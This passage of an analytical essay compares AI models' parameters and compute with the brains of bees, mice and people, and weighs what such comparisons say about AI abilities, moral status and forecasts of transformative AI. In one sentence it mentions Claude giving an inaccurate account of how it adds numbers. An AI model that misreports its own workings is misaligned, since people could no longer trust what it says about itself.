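| GPT-3 | 1.75 × 10^11 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 × 10^12 | 10^13 | perhaps 3 × 10^24 |
| Tesla's car computer | depends on the network it runs | at most 1.4 × 10^14 | none (training happens elsewhere) |

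The synapse figures start from neuron counts of about one million in a honeybee, 70 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a person. People have 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The ranges for the bee and the mouse assume the same ratio, which may be wrong for either animal.

Running compute for the human brain is Carlsmith's favoured figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, and the animals' figures are smaller in proportion to their neurons. A language model uses about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter that takes part, one to multiply and one to add. All of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take part, so at 100 tokens per second it uses

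2 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 100 = 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

According to Mistral (2026), only 52 billion of Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters are active for each token, which brings its figure down to 10^13. Both figures assume a speed of 100 tokens per second. At ten tokens per second, which is closer to the pace at which people read, they would be a tenth as high. The rule also leaves out the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

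Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The total for Mistral Large 4 assumes 10^13 tokens, the order of magnitude that *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026) gives for the largest networks. For the animals, the total is running compute multiplied by a lifetime of 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) for the person, two years for the mouse and six weeks for the bee.

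Mistral Large 4 ranks a little above a mouse by parameter count and about a hundred to a thousand times below a person. Its running compute equals that of ten mice, or a hundredth of a person's. Its training may have used as much compute as three people's brains do in 32 years. GPT-3 has a sixth as many parameters as Mistral Large 4 but needs more than three times the running compute, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the measure. The car's computer has more running compute than either, at about a seventh of a human brain's.

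AI compares most favorably with humans on training compute. By outside estimates, xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the human total in the table. But a model starts training from random numbers, whereas a baby's brain starts with a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. The amount of text differs even more than the compute. Mordecki, a mathematician who calls his comparisons crude, estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, at least ten thousand times fewer than the largest models process in training.

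An AI system's place on the scale also depends on the estimate of the human brain's computing power. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, Mistral Large 4 matches a human brain. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the range, it matches about an eighth of a mouse brain.

### Peaks, precision and copies

Tesla rates its computer at 144 trillion operations per second, but this is a maximum that a chip reaches only when data arrive fast enough to keep every part of it busy. The figure for the brain is closer to an average, because it is based on typical firing rates. Rating brains by their fastest bursts of firing, as manufacturers rate chips by their peak speed, would give a much larger number and put the car lower on the scale.

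Chips also work faster on less precise numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) lists the peak rates of Nvidia's B200, a chip for data centres. With 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, it reaches 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the equivalent of 18 human brains at 10^15 each. With 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulations, it reaches 4 × 10^13, a twenty-fifth of one brain. Newer chips aren't always faster. Nvidia's B100 is nearly twice as fast as the older H100 with 8-bit numbers but half as fast with 64-bit ones. Tesla's rating is for 8-bit whole numbers, so its operations aren't floating-point operations. It's unclear which precision is a fair match for a brain, whose signals are noisy.

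A data centre can use one set of chips to serve many people at once. Mistral's examples for running Large 4 use eight graphics processors, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Eight B200s working on 8-bit numbers have a combined peak of 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 10^13 FLOP/s per conversation, they could support about 7,000 conversations, though in practice the number would be much lower. The chips together are comparable to 72 human brains, and each conversation to ten mouse brains. The comparison for each conversation seems more relevant to understanding, because it describes what a user is talking to, and no conversation can draw on the work done for the others.

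Idle parameters cause a similar problem. Mistral Large 4 contains 128 separate groups of parameters, called experts. For each token, the model uses four of them, plus one that it always uses. It therefore uses only about 5% of its parameters at a time, although different tokens use different experts and a long answer may involve most of them. Counting only the parameters in use can change a ranking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion, but DeepSeek uses 16 billion for each token and GLM uses 18 billion.

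Comparing only a model's active parameters with all of a brain's synapses would be unfair, because most synapses are also idle at any moment. Each does something only when a spike arrives. Total parameters and total synapses are better for comparing how much the systems can store, while the compute used to run them is better for comparing how much processing they do.

### Insects, mice and moral status

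The table includes GPT-3 because of an influential claim by Bostrom and Shulman (2023). In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, they wrote that typical machine-learning models seemed comparable to insects in complexity and computing needs, and that the largest, such as GPT-3, were approaching the scale of mouse brains. They drafted the paper in 2020 and offered its propositions for discussion, saying they weren't ready to endorse them with confidence.

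GPT-3's parameter count falls within the range for the number of synapses in a mouse's brain. The compute needed to run GPT-3 matches that of a mouse's brain at about three tokens per second and greatly exceeds it at 100. The claim about insects also depends on whether we compare parameters or compute. EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier that Carlsmith used in his estimate, needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten images a second, the same as the bee in the table. But it has only about nine million parameters, at most a hundredth of the number of synapses in a bee's brain. Its compute is high relative to its parameter count because it applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

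Bostrom and Shulman asked whether such systems might have moral status, meaning that their interests matter to some degree for their own sake. They don't infer this from scale alone, but computing power is relevant under what they call the "cognitive capacity requirement", the view that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. A very small system might fail this requirement. Even if a large system met it, as a large weather simulation might, we would need other evidence that the system was conscious. Bostrom and Shulman give no figure for how much computation is significant, so we can't use the requirement to judge whether a mouse-sized model has enough.

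Most of the other evidence Bostrom and Shulman offer concerns behaviour. Suppose engineers train a program to control a virtual animal and penalise it whenever sensors in the animal's limbs register damage. The program could learn to protect an injured limb, look for a virtual painkiller and plan routes that avoid injury. Researchers use behaviour like this to identify pain in real animals. Bostrom and Shulman accept that the program might still lack some crucial internal feature. But they argue that evolution is also a general optimisation process, so we shouldn't be too surprised if another such process produced the same features.

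This is a reasonable case for taking the possibility seriously, but it is weaker than the case for a real animal. When a mouse favours an injured leg, we think its behaviour expresses pain partly because it has nerves like ours and shares an ancestor with us, whereas the virtual animal has only the behaviour.

Bostrom and Shulman also warn against relying on appearances. A flexible program that worked only with spreadsheets might share the important properties of a sentient animal, even though people would not find it appealing. They expect AI systems to reach the moral status of some animals before they reach that of people, so protections would be due well before AI matched human abilities. They recommend that developers store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced systems later, and suggest spending roughly 0.1% of the cost of running a system on this.

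Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, 7,000 conversations on eight chips could matter morally 7,000 times as much as one conversation, provided that any of them involved experience. But the proposition may not apply here, because the chips process many conversations together, and Bostrom and Shulman had independent runs in mind.

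### The capacities that GPT-3 lacked

Theories that give people a higher moral status than most animals often appeal to particular mental capacities. Bostrom and Shulman listed about a dozen that AI systems at the time had only in narrow or rudimentary forms. The list included abstract and complex thought, deliberation, long-term planning, creativity, emotion, self-reflection, awareness of one's own nature, caring about the future, second-order desires (wanting to have different desires), autonomous choice and responsiveness to reasons.

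Part of this list is now out of date. In 2025, models solved new Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, so it is hard to call their abstract thought rudimentary. Some models write out intermediate steps, check them and change course before answering, which deserves to be called deliberation, at least in the functional sense. GPT-6 Astra needed more than rudimentary planning to get its results on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard harness.

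Creativity is a less clear case. Writing in November 2026, Mordecki expected AI to transform how mathematicians solve problems, but he thought it could not yet produce new theories or essentially new problems, though probably only for a while. This standard is demanding, since few people ever produce a new mathematical theory. Models have gone well beyond GPT-3 by a more ordinary standard, such as finding an unexpected way to prove a result.

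AI systems have also become better at making choices on their own. A system that decides which experiments to try in an unfamiliar game has at least some agency. Shiller, who wrote most of his paper in 2025, says that language models lack agency, decision-making processes and coherence over time, but that description now seems too sweeping.

AI models' self-knowledge has not clearly improved as much as their other abilities, as Claude's inaccurate account of how it adds numbers suggests. Models also respond unevenly to reasons, since absurd premises can make them less likely to accept a valid argument. People have both faults, so neither fault proves that models lack self-knowledge or the ability to respond to reasons.

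Emotion, second-order desires and caring about the future are harder to assess. A language model can write convincingly about all three because its training data contain many examples of such writing. GPT-3 could already do this to some extent, and if a later model does it more convincingly, that isn't strong evidence that it has acquired these capacities. Progress has therefore been clearest in capacities that performance tests can measure, and least clear in some that matter most to a being's welfare.

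### How many digital minds?

Shiller uses comparisons with brains to estimate how many "digital minds" there will be. He uses the term for AI systems with five traits that make them look like candidates for moral consideration: stable goals, a stable personality, the ability to deal with an environment, the ability to learn and develop, and flexible intelligence. He leaves open whether such systems would have any experiences. He says that current AI systems have moral status only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy those theories in some way that isn't obvious.

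To measure how strongly a system qualifies, he scores each trait from 1 to 3, adds the scores and computes

(total score)² / 225,

so that a system with full marks gets 1. A future "virtual friend" that scored 3 on four traits and 2 on the other would get 14²/225, or 0.87. He squares the total because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. The formula is arbitrary at the bottom end, where a system with the lowest score on everything still gets 0.11. It also contains no measure of computing power.

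Shiller uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how many digital minds the world's chips could support. He projects the total FLOP/s available, assumes that some fraction goes to digital minds, and divides by the amount one mind needs. For a human-sized mind, he uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. He adds that a mind alone might need only 10^13 or 10^14, since much of the brain runs the body and people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He also considers benchmarks based on AI systems. Counting 100 tokens as one second of a mind's activity, he gets 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for Llama-2 7B, a small language model with seven billion parameters.

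The choice of benchmark changes the estimated number of digital minds about 700-fold. His moderate projection for 2035 is 7.45 × 10^24 FLOP/s. If digital minds got 0.01% of that, there would be enough for 532 million minds the size of Llama-2 7B, but only 745,000 the size of a human brain.

This matters for one of Shiller's main conclusions, that computing power is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds. He separately estimates how many there will be in 2035 from what people might use them for, and his median is 253 million. The chips could easily support that many minds of the smaller size, but they would fall far short at the human size unless most of the minds were idle nearly all the time or digital minds received a much larger share of the chips. Shiller prefers the smaller benchmark for a fair reason: future AI will probably resemble today's models more than brains. But he concedes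 that current language models are not strongly minded, so he is guessing that a better-designed model of that size would be.

Some of his figures are also inconsistent. He puts a mouse at 10^12 FLOP/s in his discussion and at 7 × 10^13 in a table. Mistral Large 4 equals ten mice using the first figure and a seventh of a mouse using the second. For Llama-3 405B he gives 8 × 10^14, close to his figure for a human brain, but his rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token gives 8.1 × 10^13 for 100 tokens. These slips don't affect the totals based on Llama-2 7B or the human brain.

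Shiller calls his overall conclusion quite tentative. Besides the problems with peak rates and precision, he points out that brains are noisy, rely on the timing of signals and do many different things in parallel, whereas graphics chips work best when applying the same operation to many numbers.

### Do more neurons mean more moral weight?

A scale that runs from insects to people can suggest that beings matter more the higher they are on it. Some writers on animal welfare have proposed something like this as a rough rule, with the number of neurons as the measure. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, explains how it would work. A person has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so a unit of a person's welfare would count 390 times as much. Suppose that a charity can raise the welfare of either ten people or 5,000 chickens by two points on a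 ten-point scale. The people gain

10 × 2 = 20,

and the chickens, after weighting, gain

5,000 × 2 / 390 ≈ 26,

so the charity should help the chickens. (Shriver's own total for the chickens is about 13, because he forgets to multiply by the two points, and he therefore recommends helping the people.) By the same rule, one person would count as much as 86,000 bees.

Rethink Priorities, the research group that published both Shriver's and Shiller's reports, considers three arguments for such a rule and concludes that none justifies relying on neuron counts alone. One argument is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and that more intelligent animals matter more. But animals with more neurons are only roughly more intelligent. How much a brain can process also depends on how many connections its neurons have, how far apart they are, how fast signals travel and how soon a neuron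 can fire again, and some of these factors favour small brains. Large bodies also need extra neurons just to sense and move. The claim that more intelligent animals matter more is harder to defend, because few people think a child's pain matters less than an adult's because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even make some pain easier to bear, for example when a patient reminds herself that it will soon be over.

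Studies of people don't support another argument, that more neurons produce more consciousness or more intense pleasure and pain. One study found that a region of the cortex was thicker in people more sensitive to pain, but others have linked greater pain to smaller volumes in areas that process pain. Neuroscientists who try to identify pain from brain scans look mainly at patterns of activity, and still have no method that works in all conditions.

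The most plausible argument for using neuron counts to judge moral status is that morally important capacities need some minimum number of neurons. To feel pain, an animal presumably has to represent where on its body the damage is and how bad it is, and connect this with what it does next. Rethink Priorities agrees that such minimums exist. But nobody knows what most of them are, and bees, with about a million neurons, have shown abilities that scientists once thought required large brains. It's better to test for the capacities directly where we can, so Rethink Priorities recommends using neuron counts as one part of a combined score.

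Shriver notes that the rule could in principle be extended to AI, if neurons merely stand for the capacity to process information, but he doesn't pursue the idea. Neither of two rival theories of the mind gives us a reason to convert FLOP/s into moral weight. On one theory, conscious states are identical to physical states of the brain, typically states of neurons. A chip has no neurons, so its FLOP/s wouldn't count. On the main rival theory, functionalism, a state is a pain because of what causes it and what it leads to. A chip could then have pains, but only if its program had states that played this role, and we would have to examine the program to find out.

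### Do bees see anything?

We don't know whether bees have experiences, so even the insect side of a comparison between AI and insects is uncertain. Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka treat the question as open in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness* and discuss how to investigate it for vision.

The case for doubt comes from blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when asked to guess, they can often point to an object there, tell which way it is moving, or avoid it as they walk. An insect that flies skilfully between branches might have only this kind of vision, and so might a car that brakes for a pedestrian. Avoiding obstacles is therefore poor evidence that either has experiences.

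But blindsight tends to be inflexible, and patients have trouble combining information from different senses or applying what they have learned in new situations. Bees can do some of these things, such as recognising by touch an object that they know by sight. Tamietto and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't assume a tiny brain rules out visual awareness. The comparison is incomplete, however, because researchers haven't given both groups all the same tests. Nobody has tested whether people with blindsight can pick out a given number of items whatever their shape or colour, as bees can, or whether bees can tell apart certain shapes that differ only in their proportions, which people with blindsight can't do. Tamietto and colleagues can only predict the results.

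Blindsight also counts against measuring consciousness by brain size. The primary visual cortex makes up only about 3% of the surface of the human cortex. People who lose it keep the great majority of their neurons but lose awareness of what is in front of them, possibly because signals from the eyes no longer reach the many other processes that could use them. A bee's brain has dense feedback loops between its visual and central regions, and Tamietto and colleagues hypothesize that these might do a similar job with far fewer neurons.

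Several experiments could test whether bees' vision resembles blindsight. Researchers could, for example, let bees bet on their choices by offering a larger reward for a correct answer if the bee first accepts a greater risk. If bees chose correctly but bet no better than chance, that would look like blindsight. If their bets tracked their accuracy, that would suggest they had some access to what they had seen.

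In another experiment, a light flashes on one side and the target always appears on the other. People and monkeys who consciously see the flash learn to look away from it and find the target faster. When they process the flash without awareness, it slows them down. If bees showed both effects, depending on how visible the flash was, unconscious vision alone would not explain the results well. The same results would be much weaker evidence about an AI system, because engineers could train a network to produce them.

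## Whether similar computing power brings similar abilities

Comparing an AI system's computing power with that of animal brains helps to predict its abilities only if similar computing power tends to bring similar abilities. Honeybees are a good test case because researchers have tested their vision for decades, and some image classifiers run on about as much computing power as a bee's brain.

### Cotra's anchors

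Ajeya Cotra relied on a version of this assumption in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she had in mind an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

Forecasters since the 1990s had argued that human-level AI would arrive when a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap. Cotra thought they had underestimated what it would take to find the right program, so she estimated the compute needed to train a transformative system as well as the compute needed to run it.

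For running compute, she started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain. She divided this by ten, because a transformative system needn't do everything a person can. Then she multiplied by a hundred, because the things people design tend to be less efficient than the things that evolved. An eye, for example, is smaller than a camera, takes less energy to make and captures more detail. (Solar panels get more energy from sunlight than leaves do, but they cost far more to make.) The result was

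10^15 ÷ 10 × 100 = 10^16 FLOP/s.

She estimated training compute using six biological anchors, which are quantities from biology that might indicate how much an AI system needs. Three of them assume a network of roughly this size and extrapolate from how training compute has grown with network size, giving estimates from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Another uses the computation a person's brain does over a lifetime, and another uses the computation animals' brains did over the whole of evolution. Altogether, her estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*.

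Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra's framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The framework's brain-sized anchors make sense only if an artificial system can do roughly what a brain does with roughly the same compute. As evidence, Cotra claimed that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute.

### Bees in a maze

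Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked the claim about bees in *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021). Shor looked for a task that both bees and AI systems had attempted and that neither was extremely bad at. Arithmetic would have been a poor choice because brains didn't evolve to do it, so a person uses a few quadrillion times more compute than a desktop computer to add two numbers. Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees only one or a few examples of each kind of image before sorting new ones.

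The results for bees came from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. They built a maze with three chambers. A bee saw a sample picture in the first chamber and flew through a hole in it into the second. There she could see four more pictures through a transparent wall, at the back of the third chamber. Each had a tube in it, and only the tube in the correct picture led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube she landed on as her choice.

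The pictures belonged to four categories: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, one of the four pictures was always identical to the sample, and the bees learned to choose it. Each bee had made about 80 rewarded visits by the time testing began on the third day. The researchers kept moving the correct picture so that the bees couldn't find it by remembering its position.

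In the hardest test, none of the four pictures was identical to the sample. If the sample was a landscape, the sugar was behind a different landscape that the bees had not seen in training. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, although nobody had trained them to match by category. They had done no better when one of the pictures was identical to the sample. Shor suspects that they couldn't see the pictures well, since each would have looked to them like an image of about 20 by 20 pixels.

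Zhang's team ruled out smell by showing that the bees chose at random among four identical pictures. The bees could also learn to tell apart two pictures from the same category, so they weren't grouping landscapes together just because they couldn't see a difference. But the team warned that bees may not attach meaning to the categories the way people probably do. The bees might only be comparing how strongly two pictures stimulate several kinds of visual cell, which would be impressive but wouldn't amount to having a concept of landscape.

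### The bee's compute and the classifier's

Shor compared the bees with a classifier that Lee and colleagues built in 2019. It sorted 32-by-32-pixel photographs into five categories with 72.8% accuracy after seeing one example of each category. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% accuracy with four options was equivalent to about 55% with five. The classifier therefore did better, though its categories were probably easier to tell apart than two kinds of flower.

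To estimate the bee's compute, Shor used the middle of Carlsmith's ranges for human neurons and assumed that bee neurons are similar. The synapses need

10^9 synapses × 0.3 spikes per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s,

and working out when each neuron fires needs

10^6 neurons × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^10 FLOP/s.

The total is 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Shor counted only a third of it, or about 4 × 10^9, because about a third of a bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, the parts of its brain that Shor took to do most of the work of vision and learning. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses

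4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 s = 2 × 10^10 FLOP.

Shor put the classifier at 2 × 10^7 FLOP per image, so the bee used about 1,000 times as much.

The five seconds are a guess. About ten bees made two visits each in a ten-minute test, or one visit every 30 seconds on average, and Shor supposed that the choice itself took much less time. The share of the brain is also uncertain. Carlsmith had guessed that recognising images takes between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex, and the bees' task could take a similar share of the mushroom bodies. The table shows how much these assumptions matter.

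| Assumption | Bee's compute per choice (FLOP) | Bee's compute ÷ classifier's |
|---|---|---|
| Shor's estimate: 5 seconds, a third of the brain | 2 × 10^10 | 1,000 |
| 1 second | 4 × 10^9 | 200 |
| 30 seconds | 1.2 × 10^11 | 6,000 |
| The whole brain | 6.5 × 10^10 | about 3,000 |
| 10% of the mushroom bodies | 2 × 10^9 | 100 |
| 0.3% of the mushroom bodies | 6 × 10^7 | 3 |
| 0.3% of the mushroom bodies, 1 second | 1.2 × 10^7 | 0.6 |

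With the last pair of assumptions, the bee is more efficient. None of these rows includes the uncertainty in Carlsmith's figures for a single neuron, which could raise or lower every ratio by a factor of nearly a hundred.

The classifier's figure is uncertain too. Shor took a published figure for another network, ResNet-18, and adjusted it for the number of layers and the size of the image:

5 × 10^8 × (12 ÷ 18) × (32 ÷ 112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10^7 FLOP.

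(Shor's formula has 122 in place of 112, apparently by mistake, so the published answer is nearer 2 × 10^7.) This adjustment assumes that the networks are otherwise alike, and Shor acknowledged that a calculation from the design of Lee's network would probably be more accurate. ResNet-18 shrinks an image considerably before most of its layers process it, whereas Lee's network begins processing the image at full size and has wider layers later on. Adding up the multiplications and additions in each layer of Lee's network gives roughly 10^9 FLOP per image. By that count, the bee uses about 20 times as much compute as the classifier, rather than 1,000 times.

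### What else the bee can do

Even a correct ratio would compare a bee, which uses the same brain to choose a picture, fly, forage and find its way home, with Lee's classifier, which only classifies. Shor thought this difference was probably the main bias in the comparison and did not know how to correct for it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the objection more specific in reply to Shor. Bees also use their vision to detect movement and judge depth, and they can probably recognise a wider range of images than the classifier, including stylised drawings. A bee that knows the right answer may also sometimes want to do something else, so it might recognise 90% of the pictures but fly to only 60% of them.

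Shah accepted that an AI system built for economically important work would also be more specialised than a person, but much less so than an image classifier. He therefore divided the factor of 1,000 by about 50 for such a system, which left a factor of 20. He called this a rough guess. Dividing the ratio of 20 from the layer-by-layer count by 50 in the same way gives 0.4, so the advantage over the brain disappears.

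Shor had other reservations. The bees had learned only to match identical pictures, while engineers had trained the classifier specifically to learn new categories from few examples. The bees also seemed to learn from far fewer examples overall, which may be because they had evolved useful knowledge about flowers and landscapes. No one can control an animal's prior knowledge the way engineers control a network's training data.

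Despite these reservations, Shor concluded that the comparison somewhat supported Cotra's approach. The factor of 1,000 wasn't enormous compared with the uncertainty about brains, and a much bigger gap would have counted against the approach. When Shor applied the full factor to Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor recommended moving it only to 2045.

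This may be reasonable for a forecast that already spans 22 orders of magnitude, but it gives little support to inference B, which requires distinguishing an insect's understanding from a mouse's. A mouse has 100 times the running compute of a bee, and a person has 1,000 times that of a mouse. If estimates based on compute can be off by a factor of 1,000 on a task as simple as sorting pictures, we can't use them to say which of these animals a system resembles.

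### Faces and sameness

Bees can also learn to tell human faces apart. *Honeybees can recognise images of complex natural scenes* cites an experiment by Adrian Dyer and colleagues, who used photographs from a standard psychological test for people. According to Shor, the researchers rewarded bees for choosing one person's photograph over a stylised drawing of a face. The bees could then pick out that photograph from photographs of other people, which they had never practised. Their choices became reasonably accurate after about 30 attempts.

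Dyer's team didn't test the bees with a second photograph of the same person, so the bees may have learned to recognise a picture rather than a face. Either way, a bee only had to learn that the face led to sugar, which doesn't require a concept of a person.

Choosing the picture that matches is better evidence of a concept, because the bees applied what they had learned to pictures they had never seen. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that bees could learn to choose either what was the same as a sample or what was different. Bees that learned the rule with smells could apply it to colours. This comes close to what Evans asked for, because the bees could combine "same" with things they had not encountered in training.

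The ability has limits. *Visual working memory in decision making by honey bees* (Zhang, Bock and colleagues, 2005) reports that bees did worse the longer they had to wait between seeing the sample and choosing. As far as these experiments show, bees use sameness only to find food. On Brandom's account, this would not be enough for a concept, because a bee can't treat "these are the same" as a reason for any further claim.

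The bee still needs strikingly little compute. Qwen3.5-27B, which did badly on Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles about sameness, uses about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second, or 500 times as much as a bee. The tasks are very different, since the bee had to pick one of a few options and the model had to work out a rule and draw a whole grid. But if abilities increased steadily with compute, we would not expect an insect to learn this rule at all.

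### Size and organisation

Birds are the usual example of animals that do a lot with small brains. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs. Irene Pepperberg trained an African grey parrot named Alex to look at two objects and say whether it was their colour, shape or material that was the same or different. He was usually right, even about objects he hadn't seen before, so he did more with words than Brandom's parrot. A grey parrot's brain weighs less than ten grams, while a cow's weighs over 400.

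But weight is a poor measure of a bird's computing power. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A grey parrot has roughly 1.6 billion neurons, more than twenty times as many as a mouse, and if compute rises in proportion to neurons, it has more than twenty times the compute too. Clever birds are therefore a good argument against ranking brains by weight but a weak one against ranking them by estimated FLOP/s.

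Bees are harder to explain in this way, because they really do have few neurons. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes one way they might manage with so few. Researchers there built a model of the parts of a bee's brain that handle vision and trained it to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign. It did much better when it scanned only the lower half of each sign, as real bees do. The scanning movement turns a complicated picture into a short sequence of signals that a few neurons can distinguish. With this method, a small network could recognise human faces.

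Lars Chittka, who worked on both the Sheffield model and Dyer's experiment with faces, thinks that speculating about brain size and intelligence makes no sense unless we know what computations a task requires. This is a little too strong. Among animals with similarly organised brains, those with more neurons tend to be more flexible, though the relationship is rough. But the Sheffield result gives a clear reason why this relationship should not hold between very different animals, since a bee that looks at the right part of a pattern, in the right order, has much less left to compute.

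A car differs even more from a bee than a bee does from a mouse. Its cameras record the whole scene many times a second, and its network processes every part of every image, including the sky. It may use most of its operations on pixels that a bee would never look at. If so, a car and a bee with equal FLOP/s would differ greatly in how much information they get about what is in front of them.

### Yudkowsky's objection

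Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks that comparisons with the brain's compute are nearly worthless for predicting AI. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imaginary conversations with Cotra's colleagues and earlier forecasters. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody thinks that AI will match people as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation very differently, and that we take the comparison of computation more seriously only because we know less about how either uses it.

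Brains and chips differ in how many steps they can take in a row. Most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, so when a person recognises something in half a second, the brain has time for no more than about 100 steps in a row. It makes up for this by using billions of neurons at once. A chip can take a billion steps in a row in a second. It can imitate neurons working in parallel by calculating each one in turn, but slow neurons working in parallel can't always imitate a long chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the last. Some tasks may therefore need far fewer operations on a chip than in a brain. Precise arithmetic is another such case, because neurons are noisy.

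Yudkowsky concludes that the computing power needed for AI depends on how much its builders know. The date when AI matches people therefore depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. We can graph the available computing power, but we can hardly measure the knowledge, and we know almost nothing about how it affects the computing power needed. A brain shows only how much computing power evolution needed, and evolution used methods very different from ours.

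A good reply to the comparison with watts is that we have evidence connecting compute to ability, at least among neural networks, but no similar evidence about watts. AI systems have improved fairly steadily as developers have used more compute to train them. Electricity has mattered mainly because it powers the computers.

Cotra also answers the point about unknown algorithms. She treats the cost of training a brain-sized network as roughly an upper limit on the cost of building transformative AI. If that method would work, then by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI with it or with a cheaper method. A better algorithm would only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

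Yudkowsky replies that the compute-intensive method might never work. In 2021, he suspected that GPT-3's design would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3's level, even if it were as large as a brain. Language models have since gone far beyond that level, which weakens this part of his objection, though developers have changed how they train them as well as how much compute they use. But Cotra's answer doesn't support inference B, because an upper limit on the compute needed to build a capable system doesn't show what a particular system with a mouse's compute has learned.

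### How quickly algorithms improve

To estimate how quickly the compute needed for a task falls as engineers learn more, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much training compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

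Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, because researchers can work directly on improving an image classification score but had no comparable measure for a system that didn't exist yet. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares her figure with later data from the research group Epoch AI, which puts the gain at about 200% a year, or a tripling of training efficiency. He attributes the gap to the choice of task, since researchers had already made the easiest improvements in matching AlexNet, while the most advanced systems still had a lot of room for better methods.

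The difference grows quickly when it compounds. Over six years, the two rates give

1.3^6 ≈ 5 and 3^6 ≈ 730.

At the faster rate, engineers in 2026 could get the same result as in 2020 with about a seven-hundredth of the training compute. That roughly 700-fold reduction is nearly as large as the ratio of a human brain's running compute to a mouse brain's. Evolution took tens of millions of years to produce the larger brain, while six years of better algorithms would produce a comparable change in what a unit of compute can do.

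These figures are for training compute, and Alexander notes that the measured rate can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, so the factor of 730 does not necessarily apply to every ability. But running compute is no more reliable as a guide to ability. GPT-3 uses more of it than Mistral Large 4, yet is far less capable.

Yudkowsky pointed out that if the compute needed for a task halved only every two or three years, 2006 methods should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. Researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train networks with several layers, and he doubted that their methods would have worked with anything close to that amount of compute. If he was right, some improvements make an ability possible in practice for the first time, rather than only reducing the compute it needs.

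The record since 2020 also supports Cotra because, in Alexander's account, no completely different approach has replaced neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Yudkowsky had thought such a replacement likely if progress took long enough. Each year, developers have had about 3.6 times as much training compute as the year before, and each unit has been about three times as useful. Together, these increases multiply what Alexander calls effective compute by about 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 or so that Cotra's model assumed. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of that model, the date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

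Compute has been quite a good guide to progress within one family of systems, as long as forecasters also count improvements in algorithms. This doesn't carry over to comparisons with animals. Engineers can retrain an old network and a new one on the same task and measure how much compute each needs. Nobody can do that with a bee, so we don't know how many of a network's operations match one of the bee's, or whether that number is the same for flying as for recognising a flower.

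### Four claims about compute

People who say that an AI system has "only" an insect's computing power, or "already" a mouse's, could mean several things. One is that computing power limits what a system can do. No system can run a program that needs more operations than its hardware can perform in the time available. But to apply this limit to a task, we have to know the minimum number of operations the task requires. Lee's classifier sorts small photographs with about 10^9 operations, so that many are enough for that task. Nobody knows the minimum for general understanding.

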